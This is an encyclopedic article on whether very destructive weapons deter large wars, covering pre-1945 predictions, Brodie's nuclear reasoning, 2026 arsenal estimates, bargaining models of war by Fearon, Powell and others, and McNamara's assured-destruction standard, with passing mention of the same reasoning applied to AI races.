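# Whether very destructive weapons deter large wars: nuclear deterrence, the Cold War record and artificial agents

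## The claim that destructive power prevents great wars

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with nuclear retaliation. It rests on a more general idea, that weapons can become so destructive that large wars stop happening. During the Cold War, from the late 1940s to 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union armed each other's enemies and came close to war several times, but they never fought a full-scale war against each other. Many people attribute this to nuclear weapons. Since 2025, writers on artificial intelligence have applied the same reasoning to races for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

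In its strongest form, the argument is that a government goes to war for something of finite value, such as a province, a friendlier regime next door or control of a sea route, while the expected damage from fighting can grow to include the whole country. So at some level of destructive power, no political aim is worth a large war, even one the government would win. Once two rivals are both past that level, and both know it, each will accept a bad settlement rather than fight. This holds even if their leaders are greedy and hostile, as long as they want their country to survive.

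The claim applies to large wars between powers that can destroy each other, not to border clashes or proxy wars. According to nuclear revolution theory, the best-known academic version of the claim, much military competition between such powers is also pointless, though critics dispute this.

### Predictions before 1945

People made this argument long before nuclear weapons existed. When Alfred Nobel, the Swedish inventor of dynamite, met the Austrian pacifist Bertha von Suttner in Zurich in 1892, he supposedly told her, "My factories may put an end to war sooner than your congresses." He reportedly predicted that once two army corps could annihilate each other within a second, civilized nations would recoil from war and dismiss their troops. Peter Nobel (2001), in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize*, presents the remark as hearsay but finds the same belief in deterrence throughout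 Alfred's letters to von Suttner.

None of Nobel's inventions came near his own standard. Ballistite, the nearly smokeless powder he tried to patent in 1887, killed men over hours and days, and the army under fire could dig in, retreat or shoot back. According to Peter Nobel, Alfred also thought the most effective way to prevent war was joint military action against any nation that broke the peace.

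Unlike Nobel, the Warsaw banker Jan Bloch researched the subject in detail. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Bloch, Jan Gotlib* (2014), he read the available military literature, consulted staff officers and tested firearms at his own expense. He published the results in six volumes. The last appeared in English in 1899 as *Is War Now Impossible?*, with a preface by the journalist W. T. Stead. Most of the lines people quote come from that preface, which is Stead's "free rendering" of his conversations with Bloch.

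Bloch's argument began with improvements in the rifle. A soldier could now fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, at longer range and without smoke to give away his position. By the estimates Bloch cited, 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed 300 yards, and attackers had to outnumber defenders by about eight to one to succeed. He expected armies to dig in as a result, and battles to last for days without deciding anything. Behind the lines, spending would climb while industry and trade broke down, until the war ended in famine, bankruptcy and the collapse of the social order. Bloch concluded that any attempt at a great war "would result in suicide", though he accepted that colonial expeditions and frontier fights would continue.

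Bloch's forecast describes the First World War remarkably well. By the end of 1914 trenches ran from the Channel to Switzerland, and by the end of 1918 the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies were gone. But he was entirely wrong to predict that governments would not start such a war. He had been partly aware of the problem. He told Stead that military men accepted his facts but not his conclusion, and that there would be terrible bloodshed until people had experienced what the new weapons could do. The German general staff planned to beat France in about six weeks. The ruin Bloch foresaw came gradually, and the men who chose war in July 1914 did not expect to suffer all of it. Each side could also hope that the other would go bankrupt first.

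Between the world wars, the bomber became the weapon expected to prevent war. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that fleets of aircraft could break a nation's will by attacking its cities. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told the House of Commons in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". In 1937 British planners expected about 600,000 dead in the first sixty days of an air war. Britain built bombers partly so that Germany would fear similar attacks.

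The fear of bombing made British leaders more cautious in the Munich crisis of 1938, but it did not prevent war a year later. German bombing then killed about 60,000 British civilians in nearly six years, a tenth of what prewar planners had expected in two months. Radar and fighters turned out to work against bombers. German cities suffered far worse, and Germany fought on until Allied armies had overrun it.

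Clever people repeatedly claimed that new weapons had made great wars irrational, and great wars kept happening, so a sceptic can reasonably doubt the claim. The best reply is that each of these weapons had specific shortcomings. Explosives and rifles did their damage too slowly and too far from the capital, and most bombs missed or never arrived. Bernard Brodie examined whether the atomic bomb of 1945 really differed on these points.

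### What Brodie thought was new

Brodie, an American naval strategist at Yale, edited and partly wrote *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). In it, he started from the fact that one to ten atomic bombs could destroy any city in the world, which changed what counts as a good defence. On their best day against Germany's V-1 flying bombs, the British stopped 97 of the 101 that approached. Brodie remarked that if the other four had been atomic bombs, the survivors in London would not have considered this a good record.

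Having more bombs than the enemy also lost much of its importance. If 2,000 bombs are enough to wreck an enemy's economy, a side with 6,000 is hardly better off than a side with 2,000. In earlier wars, a country generally had to beat the enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's cities, so the stronger side could expect to suffer less. With atomic bombs, the losing side can still destroy the winner. An aggressor who must expect retaliation gains little from burning the other side's cities a few hours before its own are burned.

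Brodie wrote that the main purpose of the military establishment had until then been to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." People often quote that sentence without its condition, which was that the United States could still retaliate after an attack. Ensuring this was Brodie's first recommendation, because he did not think the bomb's existence alone kept the peace.

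He was also writing about the future. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946, the Soviet Union had none until 1949, and both would have had to deliver them by aircraft, which fighters could shoot down. Two later inventions made his picture much more accurate. The first was the thermonuclear weapon, which draws much of its energy from fusing hydrogen and has no practical upper limit on its power. The first full-scale American test, in 1952, released about 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. (Many such explosions might also cool the climate, an effect called nuclear winter, which bears on how much damage is enough to deter.) The second was the long-range missile, which the Soviet Union first tested successfully in 1957. It crosses between continents in about half an hour, and no defence could reliably stop it.

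So the damage that Bloch expected over years could now happen in an afternoon, and no general staff could plan to finish a war before suffering it. This speed also created a danger, because a missile that could reach a city in half an hour could also hit a bomber base before the bombers had left.

### Terms

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that would outweigh its expected gain. The United States, for example, threatened nuclear war if Soviet armies invaded West Germany. Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in *Arms and Influence* (1966), means using a threat to make someone act or give something up. In October 1962, President Kennedy used a threat to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Schelling thought compellence was generally harder than deterrence, partly because the target has to be seen backing down.

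A first strike is an opening nuclear attack, usually meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities. A surprise Soviet attack on American missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports would have been both a first strike and a counterforce attack.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike. Britain keeps a missile submarine on patrol at all times so that it could retaliate even if an enemy had destroyed the whole country. When two sides both have this capability, the condition between them is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this condition by the late 1960s. Either could have attacked first, but it would have lost its own cities the same day. Two countries can be in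 a state of MAD without either having chosen it as a policy.

A state starts a preventive war because it expects its opponent to be stronger later, as when German generals in 1914 urged war before Russia finished rearming around 1917. It launches a preemptive attack because an enemy seems about to strike. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967. Secure second-strike forces on both sides remove most of the benefit of either kind of attack. But while one side is still building such forces, its rival has a reason to attack before they are ready.

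### Arsenals and treaty limits in 2026

*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bomber bases, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on high alert. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated count for the Federation of American Scientists, breaks the total down by country. The last column of the table uses SIPRI's figures.

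| Country | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Roughly stable in 2025 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Roughly stable in 2025 |
| China | 620 | 620 | Growing faster than any other |
| France | 290 | 370 | President ordered an increase in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Growth expected under a higher ceiling |
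| India | 190 | 190 | Grew slightly in 2025 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Accumulating fissile material |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Modernizing |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Speeding up production of fissile material |

These are estimates, and very rough ones for the more secretive states. The world total is far below its 1986 peak of about 70,300, and most of the fall happened in the 1990s. It is still falling slowly, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*. They interpret China's deployment of a small number of warheads and its development of an early-warning system as an effort to strengthen its second strike.

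No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, signed in 2010, held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired in February 2026. Russian officials then said Russia would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August.

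Nothing formal has replaced it. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), a December editorial from a group that campaigns for arms reductions, says President Trump rejected Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the limits, and that the United States is not negotiating with Russia or China. Washington wants China included, but China refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they declared again that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement that Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traces to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, noted that they set no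 timetable and announced no arms control talks.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether either country has since exceeded the old limits. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and the United States has 1,670. Both figures are above the treaty limit of 1,550, but they include bombs stored at bomber bases, which the treaty counted differently, so they are not evidence of a build-up. However, SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more warheads, Russia by putting more on each missile and the United States perhaps by reactivating empty launchers.

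Brodie's reasoning implies that a few hundred extra warheads should hardly matter, since both countries have had enough to ruin each other for decades. But the argument depends on more than the amount of damage.

### Four conditions

Destructive power can prevent a large war only if the damage would be great enough to deter leaders and they foresee it. The First World War was destructive enough, at least in the sense that the losing governments would not have accepted the damage beforehand, but Europe's leaders did not foresee it in 1914.

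To deter an attack, a country's weapons must also be able to survive it. If a country keeps a thousand warheads at three airfields, a surprise attack might destroy them all. Its large arsenal may then make war more likely, because a frightened neighbour has a reason to strike first and the country's own commanders have a reason to fire early.

Deterrence also requires the other side to believe the threat. A threat to retaliate for the destruction of one's own cities is fairly easy to believe, but it is harder to believe a threat made over an ally's territory or a disputed island when carrying it out would mean national suicide. More destructive power doesn't make such a threat more believable and may make it less so, since carrying it out would be more obviously insane.

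Finally, deterrence requires that nobody start a war by mistake. The argument so far concerns what a government would choose, but a false radar reading or an officer acting without orders could start a war that no government chose. Matt Korda of SIPRI doubts that even deliberate choices will be sound, warning that leaders in increasingly authoritarian systems may not get accurate information in a crisis, or act rationally on what they get.

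A state can strengthen one of these conditions at the expense of another. Keeping missiles on high alert helps them survive an attack, because their crews can launch them before the incoming warheads land. But it also leaves the crews and the president only minutes to find out whether the attack is real.

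## How the cost of war changes the choice between fighting and bargaining

Governments in a dispute can usually make a deal instead of fighting, so the destructiveness of their weapons matters mainly because it changes which deals each would accept. The standard way to analyze this comes from the American political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995). War harms everyone in it, so whatever the result, both sides would have done better to agree on that result beforehand. Fearon asked what stops them from doing so.

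### The bargaining range

Suppose countries A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a province they could divide. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The war destroys a share d of the prize's value, whoever wins. This notation comes from the political scientist Robert Powell, who measures damage as a share of the prize in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Fearon instead subtracts a separate cost from each side.

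Fighting gives A p(1 − d) on average, so A will accept any settlement that gives it more. Fighting gives B (1 − p)(1 − d) on average, so B will accept anything above that. These amounts add up to 1 − d, while a peaceful settlement divides the full 1. The difference, d, is the width of the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

If A has a 60% chance of winning and the war would destroy a fifth of the province's value, A will accept no less than 0.48 of the original value and B no less than 0.32. Any division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 is better for both than war. If the war would destroy half the value, the range widens to between 0.30 and 0.80.

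Some prizes are hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and Fearon notes that nobody seems to have suggested that the candidates take turns. But governments can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another. The United States bought Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba before going to war over it in 1898. Powell argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal, because the two sides could draw lots with the same odds of winning as in a war and avoid the damage. However, the side that lost the draw could still fight.

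### Disagreement about who would win

The calculation so far assumes that A and B agree on p. Suppose instead that A puts its own chance of winning at a, and B puts its own chance at b. A now insists on a(1 − d) and B insists on b(1 − d), and no division satisfies both if

(1 − d)(a + b) > 1.

When the two sides agree about their strength, their estimated chances of winning, a and b, add up to 1, and any damage at all leaves room for a deal. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, the sum is 1.4. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2), each side demands 0.56 of the original prize. Together they demand more than the whole prize, so they fight. At d = 0.3 each demands 0.49, and a deal is just possible. The damage threshold, above which they no longer choose war, is a little under 0.29. If both sides are certain of victory, the sum reaches its maximum of 2, so a deal is possible at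 any level of overconfidence once war would destroy at least half the prize.

Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War. In February 1904 the Japanese chief of staff gave his country an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, and turned down repeated Japanese offers of compromise over Korea and Manchuria. If "almost sure" means 95%, the two estimates add up to 1.45, and a settlement could have satisfied both sides only if war would have destroyed at least about 31% of the prize.

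Japan knew more than Russia about both armies, so it could in principle have corrected the Russian estimate. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a detailed explanation of how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. Fearon thinks the real obstacle is that governments have private information and good reasons to lie about it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. He was telling the truth, but three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

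Such wars are hard to explain if leaders are purely rational, because a rational leader would treat a well-informed opponent's refusal to back down as a reason to think less of their own side's chances. Fearon says he doesn't know of a single clear case in which leaders reasoned this way in a crisis, and he suspects that limited reasoning may explain more of these disagreements than secret information does. The threshold is the same in either case, since it depends only on what each side believes.

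Meeting this condition also means only that an acceptable deal exists. A may still demand more than B will give because A doesn't know B's limit. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

Powell has a different objection. He doubts that secrets about strength can explain long wars, because a few years of fighting should teach both sides how strong they are. Baliga and Sjöström disagree in *Long Wars* (2026). In their model, a strong country can convince its opponent of its strength only by fighting for a long time, which can make a long war unavoidable.

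### Promises that nobody can enforce

Powell's main evidence comes from 1939. British leaders spent much of the 1930s unsure what Hitler wanted. As they learned more, they became less willing to make a deal, which suggests that uncertainty was not the whole problem. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he did not "see any way of accommodating" Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Land such as Czechoslovakia was also a source of military power, so conceding it would have put Germany in a stronger position to demand more.

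Powell calls this a commitment problem. A deal exists that both sides prefer to war, but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it. Preventive war is the clearest case. Suppose the dispute lasts for two equally important periods, and a rising country's chance of winning a war rises from p1 in the first to p2 in the second. If its declining rival attacks in the first period and wins, the rival keeps what remains of the prize in both periods, so attacking is worth 2(1 − p1)(1 − d) to the rival on average.

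If the declining country waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the riser will give it only what it could then get by fighting, which is (1 − p2)(1 − d). The riser would happily promise more today to avoid an attack, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was strong. So the declining country attacks if 2(1 − p1)(1 − d) is greater than 1 + (1 − p2)(1 − d), which simplifies to

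(1 − d)(1 + p2 − 2p1) > 1.

In one example, a rising country's chance of winning a war goes from 20% to 80%. If war destroys 20% of the prize, attacking now is worth 1.28 to the declining country and waiting is worth 1.16, so it attacks. If war destroys 30%, attacking now is worth 1.12 and waiting is worth 1.14, so it waits.

As Fearon points out, the declining country in this model fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack by its rival. Germany's worry in 1914 about Russian rearmament fits this description. Once it was stronger, Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without invading anyone, and Germany would have had little reason to trust a Russian promise of restraint. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same reasoning to humans facing AI systems that rapidly become more capable.

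If the dispute lasts two periods, war damage of half the prize is again enough to prevent war, however much power shifts. But the damage needed depends heavily on how long the dispute lasts. If it lasts ten periods, and the rising country's chance of winning a war is 20% in the first and 80% in the other nine, the declining country attacks unless war would destroy at least about 84% of the prize. It has much more to lose by waiting, and the rising country's generous offer in the first period hardly makes up for that.

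The result also depends on which country keeps the savings from peace. Powell models a dispute that never ends, in which the declining country keeps those savings after the shift in power. Very patient countries then go to war only if the increase in the rising country's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, exceeds d. If that chance rises from 20% to 80%, d must be below 37.5% for war to occur. In a related model of bargaining over strategic territory, he finds that a sudden jump in power of any size can lead to war when the rising side makes all the offers.

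Damage greater than the value of everything in dispute removes the motive for preventive war, however long the future. Damage equal to half the prize does not always do so. Powell's d can't exceed 1, but Fearon counts the costs of war separately and sets no such limit. His approach suits nuclear weapons better, because a country that fights over a province can lose its capital. If its expected losses exceed the value of the province for all time, it does better to give the province away.

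An advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. Suppose A and B are equally strong, but whichever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning. To hold back, each needs a settlement worth at least 0.7(1 − d). Two overconfident sides would demand the same, but here both sides judge their chances correctly. They fight at d = 0.2 and can settle at d = 0.3. Fearon doubts that this advantage has started many wars on its own. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until July. He thinks a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range and makes the other problems worse.

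Powell also points out that peace costs money. If deterring a rival year after year costs more than a war that might eliminate it, a government may choose the war. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring it indefinitely might oblige the United States to ask whether it had a duty to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". Once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities, no saving on the defence budget could justify starting a war.

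### What the thresholds assume

These calculations treat a country as one rational person, but the people who choose a war may gain from it while others suffer the damage. Powell shows how far this can move the threshold. Suppose a ruling faction has an even chance of staying in power after a settlement but is sure to stay after a victory, and whoever is out of power gets nothing. If its country has a 70% chance of winning, the faction prefers war to any settlement the other side would offer until the damage reaches about 41%, even though both countries agree about their strength. If the faction has only a 10% chance of staying in power after a settlement, the threshold is about 86%.

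Whether leaders fight or bargain also depends on their attitude to risk. Fearon assumes that they would prefer half the prize for certain to an even chance of all or nothing. A compulsive gambler would prefer the even chance, and might fight where the formulas predict a deal. Fearon thinks few leaders have been like this, though Hitler may have been one.

The thresholds also assume that the winner suffers. If A could win without suffering any damage, and each side still put its own chance of winning at 70%, A would insist on 0.7 of the prize however much damage B would suffer. B would accept the remaining 0.3 only if the war would destroy at least 57% of the prize's value to B. If A were also certain of winning, it would demand the whole prize. Making the war more destructive for B would make B more willing to surrender, but would not lead A to demand less.

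### Room for extortion

Two countries can also use the threat of mutual ruin to extract concessions from each other. If they are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of what they are disputing, the worst deal either will accept is 40% of it. If war would destroy nine tenths, either will accept 5%. More destructive weapons therefore make agreement easier to find, but they also make very unfair agreements acceptable. Which country gets the worse deal depends largely on which is more willing to run a shared risk of disaster. Using that risk to win concessions is called brinkmanship.

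Using the threat of war to extract concessions can still lead to war, because the victim may refuse. In Fearon's model, suppose A makes a single demand, which B either accepts or fights over. The two are evenly matched, and A knows its own cost of war but not B's, which is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum. If A's cost is 10% of the prize's value and B's maximum is 40%, A does best to demand 65% of the prize, and there is a 37.5% chance that B will fight.

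If all the costs double, A's best demand rises to 80%, but the chance of war is still 37.5%, because A uses B's greater fear of war entirely to ask for more. If the costs are ten times the original ones, A demands the whole prize, and the chance of war drops to 12.5% because A has nothing left to add to its demand.

Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019) finds that when both sides can make demands, a higher cost of war can make conflict more likely. Each player in the model decides whether to challenge the division of a territory, without knowing how costly a challenge would be for the other. If only one challenges, the other can give way. If both do, they are committed to incompatible claims and must fight. For two equally matched players, raising the cost of war at first makes conflict more likely, because each expects to extract more from the other. Conflict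 becomes less likely only when the cost of war, plus any gain in the chance of victory from moving first, exceeds half the value of the whole territory. By then, a player that had made no claim would already surrender everything to a challenger, so greater damage increases the fear of fighting but not the reward for a challenge.

Baliga and Sjöström think this may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars. Khrushchev once told an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to either side, but that the West would be the one that had to cross a frontier. Their result assumes that players can't back down after making a claim. Khrushchev sometimes backed down, so the model probably exaggerates the danger of two simultaneous challenges.

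### Why more weapons can make peace less secure

A country may also attack because it fears being attacked. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk*, study two groups that repeatedly choose between keeping the peace and launching a surprise attack. Lasting peace is worth P to a group. A group gets F if it surprises the other, W if both attack at once, and S if the other surprises it, where F > W > S.

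If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, they can count on each other to keep it, and the only threat is the temptation to attack. Peace can last as long as its value, P, is at least as large as F, the attacker's payoff from fighting. More weapons on both sides make any war more painful, even for the attacker, so here they lower F and always help preserve peace.

The calculation changes if each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth. A group close to the point where it would attack can't tell whether its rival's estimate is a little higher or a little lower, so it has to treat an attack by the rival as about as likely as not. Keeping the peace then gives it the average of P and S, and attacking gives it the average of F and W. It keeps the peace only if

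P > F + W − S.

In the 2008 working paper, Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that this condition applies even when the estimates are almost perfectly accurate, provided they remain private. The new part, W − S, is what a group gains by attacking when it expects an attack anyway. More weapons reduce F, but if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than anyone else, they increase W − S by more than they reduce F. The invented payoffs below illustrate this, with lasting peace worth 10.

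| Weapons on both sides | Strike first (F) | Both attack (W) | Be surprised (S) | F + W − S | Does peace last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spears | 8 | 6 | 5 | 9 | Yes |
| Machine guns | 7 | 5 | 1 | 11 | No |
| Large nuclear arsenals | −99 | −99.5 | −100 | −98.5 | Yes |

Every kind of war is worse with machine guns than with spears, and a surprise attack still leaves the attacker worse off than peace would. But a group caught unprepared now loses almost everything, so both sides have a reason to shoot first. With large nuclear arsenals, a surprise attack is ruinous for the attacker, and it makes little difference who started the war.

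Chassang and Padró i Miquel use this to reconcile two common beliefs, that nuclear weapons helped prevent a direct war between the superpowers and that cheap semi-automatic rifles contribute to civil wars in Africa. They take both beliefs from other writers and don't test either. They also find that unequal strength can sometimes help keep the peace, because the stronger group has little to fear and the weaker one gains little by attacking first. This works only if the weaker group can still do enough damage to make an attack on it unattractive. In separate work on defensive weapons, they conclude that a country which acquires them alone weakens the peace, because it has less retaliation to fear.

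The reassuring result in the last row of the table depends on an assumption about surprise attacks. Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that the gap between W and S is smallest when arsenals are very large. This assumption is reasonable if a country can still retaliate after a first strike. Two nuclear powers that could each destroy the other's bombers on the ground are closer to the groups with machine guns, however many bombs they own.

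## How much damage is enough to deter

A theorist can model the damage from war as a share of the prize, but a defence ministry has to decide how many missiles to build. In the early 1960s the US Air Force wanted thousands of intercontinental missiles, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, needed a basis for limiting the number. His standard was "assured destruction", the ability to destroy an attacker as a functioning society even after absorbing a surprise attack.

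### McNamara's standard

In November 1962 McNamara suggested to President Kennedy that killing 25% of the Soviet population and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be damage that no industrialized country could tolerate. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* reprints the memo. *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, two of McNamara's analysts, gives a later, lower standard of 20 to 25% of the population and half of industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarizes the book.

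To work out how many warheads this would take, the Pentagon counted in equivalent megatons. The area a blast destroys grows roughly as its energy to the power of two-thirds, so a one-megaton warhead has ten times the energy of a 100-kiloton warhead but destroys only about 4.6 times the area. McNamara's 1964 figures, below, are for one-megaton warheads that reach Soviet cities, whose people have little protection from fallout. The last column is calculated from the others.

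| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Added deaths per 100 added warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 11% | 50% | 25 million |
| 200 | 46 million | 19% | 65% | 21 million |
| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 74% | 11 million |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 77% | 6.5 million |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 45% | 79% | 3.8 million |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 80% | 2.3 million |

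A force of 400 warheads is the smallest in the table that meets the 1962 standard. Doubling it to 800 would destroy only another 3% of Soviet industry, because the attacker would run out of large cities to target. McNamara noted that beyond about 850 warheads, the additional targets would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

The number of warheads needed depended heavily on the assumptions. In Enthoven and Smith's version of the table, 200 warheads kill 21% of the population and destroy 72% of industry, which meets the looser standard. If the Soviet Union had built fallout shelters nationwide, 400 warheads would have killed only 21% of the population, and meeting the 1962 standard would have taken more than 400.

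The curve flattens because of where Soviet citizens lived, so it doesn't measure what Soviet leaders feared. McNamara knew this, and in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) he told President Johnson that the United States "cannot and need not state with precision" how much destruction would deter. Enthoven and Smith called the standard the secretary's judgment, which the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. It was most useful in arguments about spending, because it showed that another thousand missiles would add little to the damage.

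It partly worked as a limit on spending. McNamara held the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, at 1,000. The annual budget for strategic offensive forces fell from $7.6 billion in fiscal year 1962 to $5.1 billion in 1967, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966). The United States still planned to have 1,710 land- and submarine-based missiles by mid-1967, over four times the 400 warheads it wanted to deliver. Some of the extra missiles were insurance in case others failed or a Soviet attack destroyed them before launch.

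But in 1968 the United States aimed only about 7% of its intercontinental missiles at cities and industry. There were many more Soviet missiles, airfields and command posts to target, and the number of American missile warheads rose from about 1,700 in 1970 to more than 7,000 in 1980. In a Natural Resources Defense Council simulation, an American attack on Russia's nuclear forces alone used 1,289 warheads and killed 8 to 12 million people. That is far below McNamara's threshold of 25% of the population, but it is enough to make "military targets only" a misleading description.

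### The case for small deterrents

American officials' estimates of how many nuclear warheads are enough to deter have differed by a factor of about twenty. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* collects them. In 1957 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, thought 232 warheads would destroy the Soviet Union, though he wanted a larger fleet so that this many would survive an attack. In 1990 Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, thought 1,000 would make a very stable deterrent. A report for the military's Strategic Command, written after the Cold War had begun to wind down, recommended about 5,000.

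Burke's approach is a version of minimum deterrence, in which a country keeps a force that can destroy an attacker's cities in retaliation but can't do much against its military. France built its doctrine on a similar idea. Pierre Gallois, an air force general who helped persuade Charles de Gaulle of it, argued that a medium-sized country only has to threaten more damage than its conquest would be worth. The Soviet Union might conceivably have accepted terrible losses to eliminate the United States, but it had much less to gain from eliminating France. De Gaulle reportedly said that nobody would lightly attack a country able to kill 80 million Russians, even if the attacker could kill 800 million French, supposing there were that many.

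When China tested its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and into the 2000s it had only about twenty missiles that could reach most of the United States. M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, found that Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping both thought a small number of weapons would deter. China's leaders may be building up their arsenal now because they doubt that the old force would survive an attack and get past American missile defences, rather than because they have changed their minds about how much damage is enough.

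Several estimates put the damage needed for deterrence at about ten cities. *MAD with aliens* (Korhonen 2013), which applies Cold War reasoning to hostile extraterrestrials, mentions a study that treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as an adequate deterrent between the United States and Russia. In 1978 the Duff-Mason report, a secret British study of how to replace the country's Polaris missiles, listed the destruction of Leningrad and about nine other cities as one option for unacceptable damage. Britain's foreign secretary, David Owen, thought the officials were asking for too much and that a million Soviet dead would be enough. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in *To Cap the Volcano* (1969) that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history".

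McNamara rejected minimum deterrence in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, partly because deterrence might fail or a war might start by accident. The United States would then want to be able to attack the Soviet forces that had not yet fired, and a force built only to destroy cities could not do that. This argument is about what to do after deterrence has failed, so it doesn't show that a small force deters less well.

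RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* raises a more serious problem for small forces. In a bad crisis, Soviet leaders might compare the damage from American retaliation with the damage they would suffer if they waited and the United States struck first. The prospect of ten million dead would be a strong reason not to start a war in peacetime, but leaders who expected to lose fifty million by waiting might accept it. So the threat of damage that deters in peacetime may be too small in a crisis, when deterrence matters most.

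### What leaders seem to have feared

Whether the threat of losing ten cities is enough to deter depends on the leaders who would decide, and there is little evidence about them. Much of that evidence is recollection, and leaders have reasons to seem braver in public than they are.

Most of the evidence suggests that leaders feared losses far smaller than McNamara's 25%. In October 1962 the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. McNamara later said that this advantage was useless, because nobody could promise Kennedy that a first strike would destroy every Soviet weapon. A handful of surviving weapons could not have killed a quarter of Americans. But Kennedy's caution does not prove that a handful would always be enough to deter, since he still blockaded Cuba and accepted some risk of war.

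Khrushchev told an Egyptian journalist that he couldn't sleep for several days after his first full briefing on nuclear weapons, until he became convinced that nobody could ever use them. During a 1972 exercise, the Soviet general staff told Leonid Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million people and destroy 85% of industry. Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. According to a general interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), he was visibly shaken and repeatedly asked the defence minister whether it was safe. His reaction shows that he feared an enormous attack, but it doesn't show how small an attack would still have frightened him.

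Mao sometimes spoke as if even enormous damage would not deter him. In Moscow in 1957 he said that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and the world would become socialist. American and Soviet officials took such remarks seriously. But in 1969, after border fighting with the Soviet Union, China's senior leaders feared a Soviet nuclear attack and left Beijing. Mao may have been bluffing in 1957, when China had no nuclear weapons and stood to gain by seeming not to fear them.

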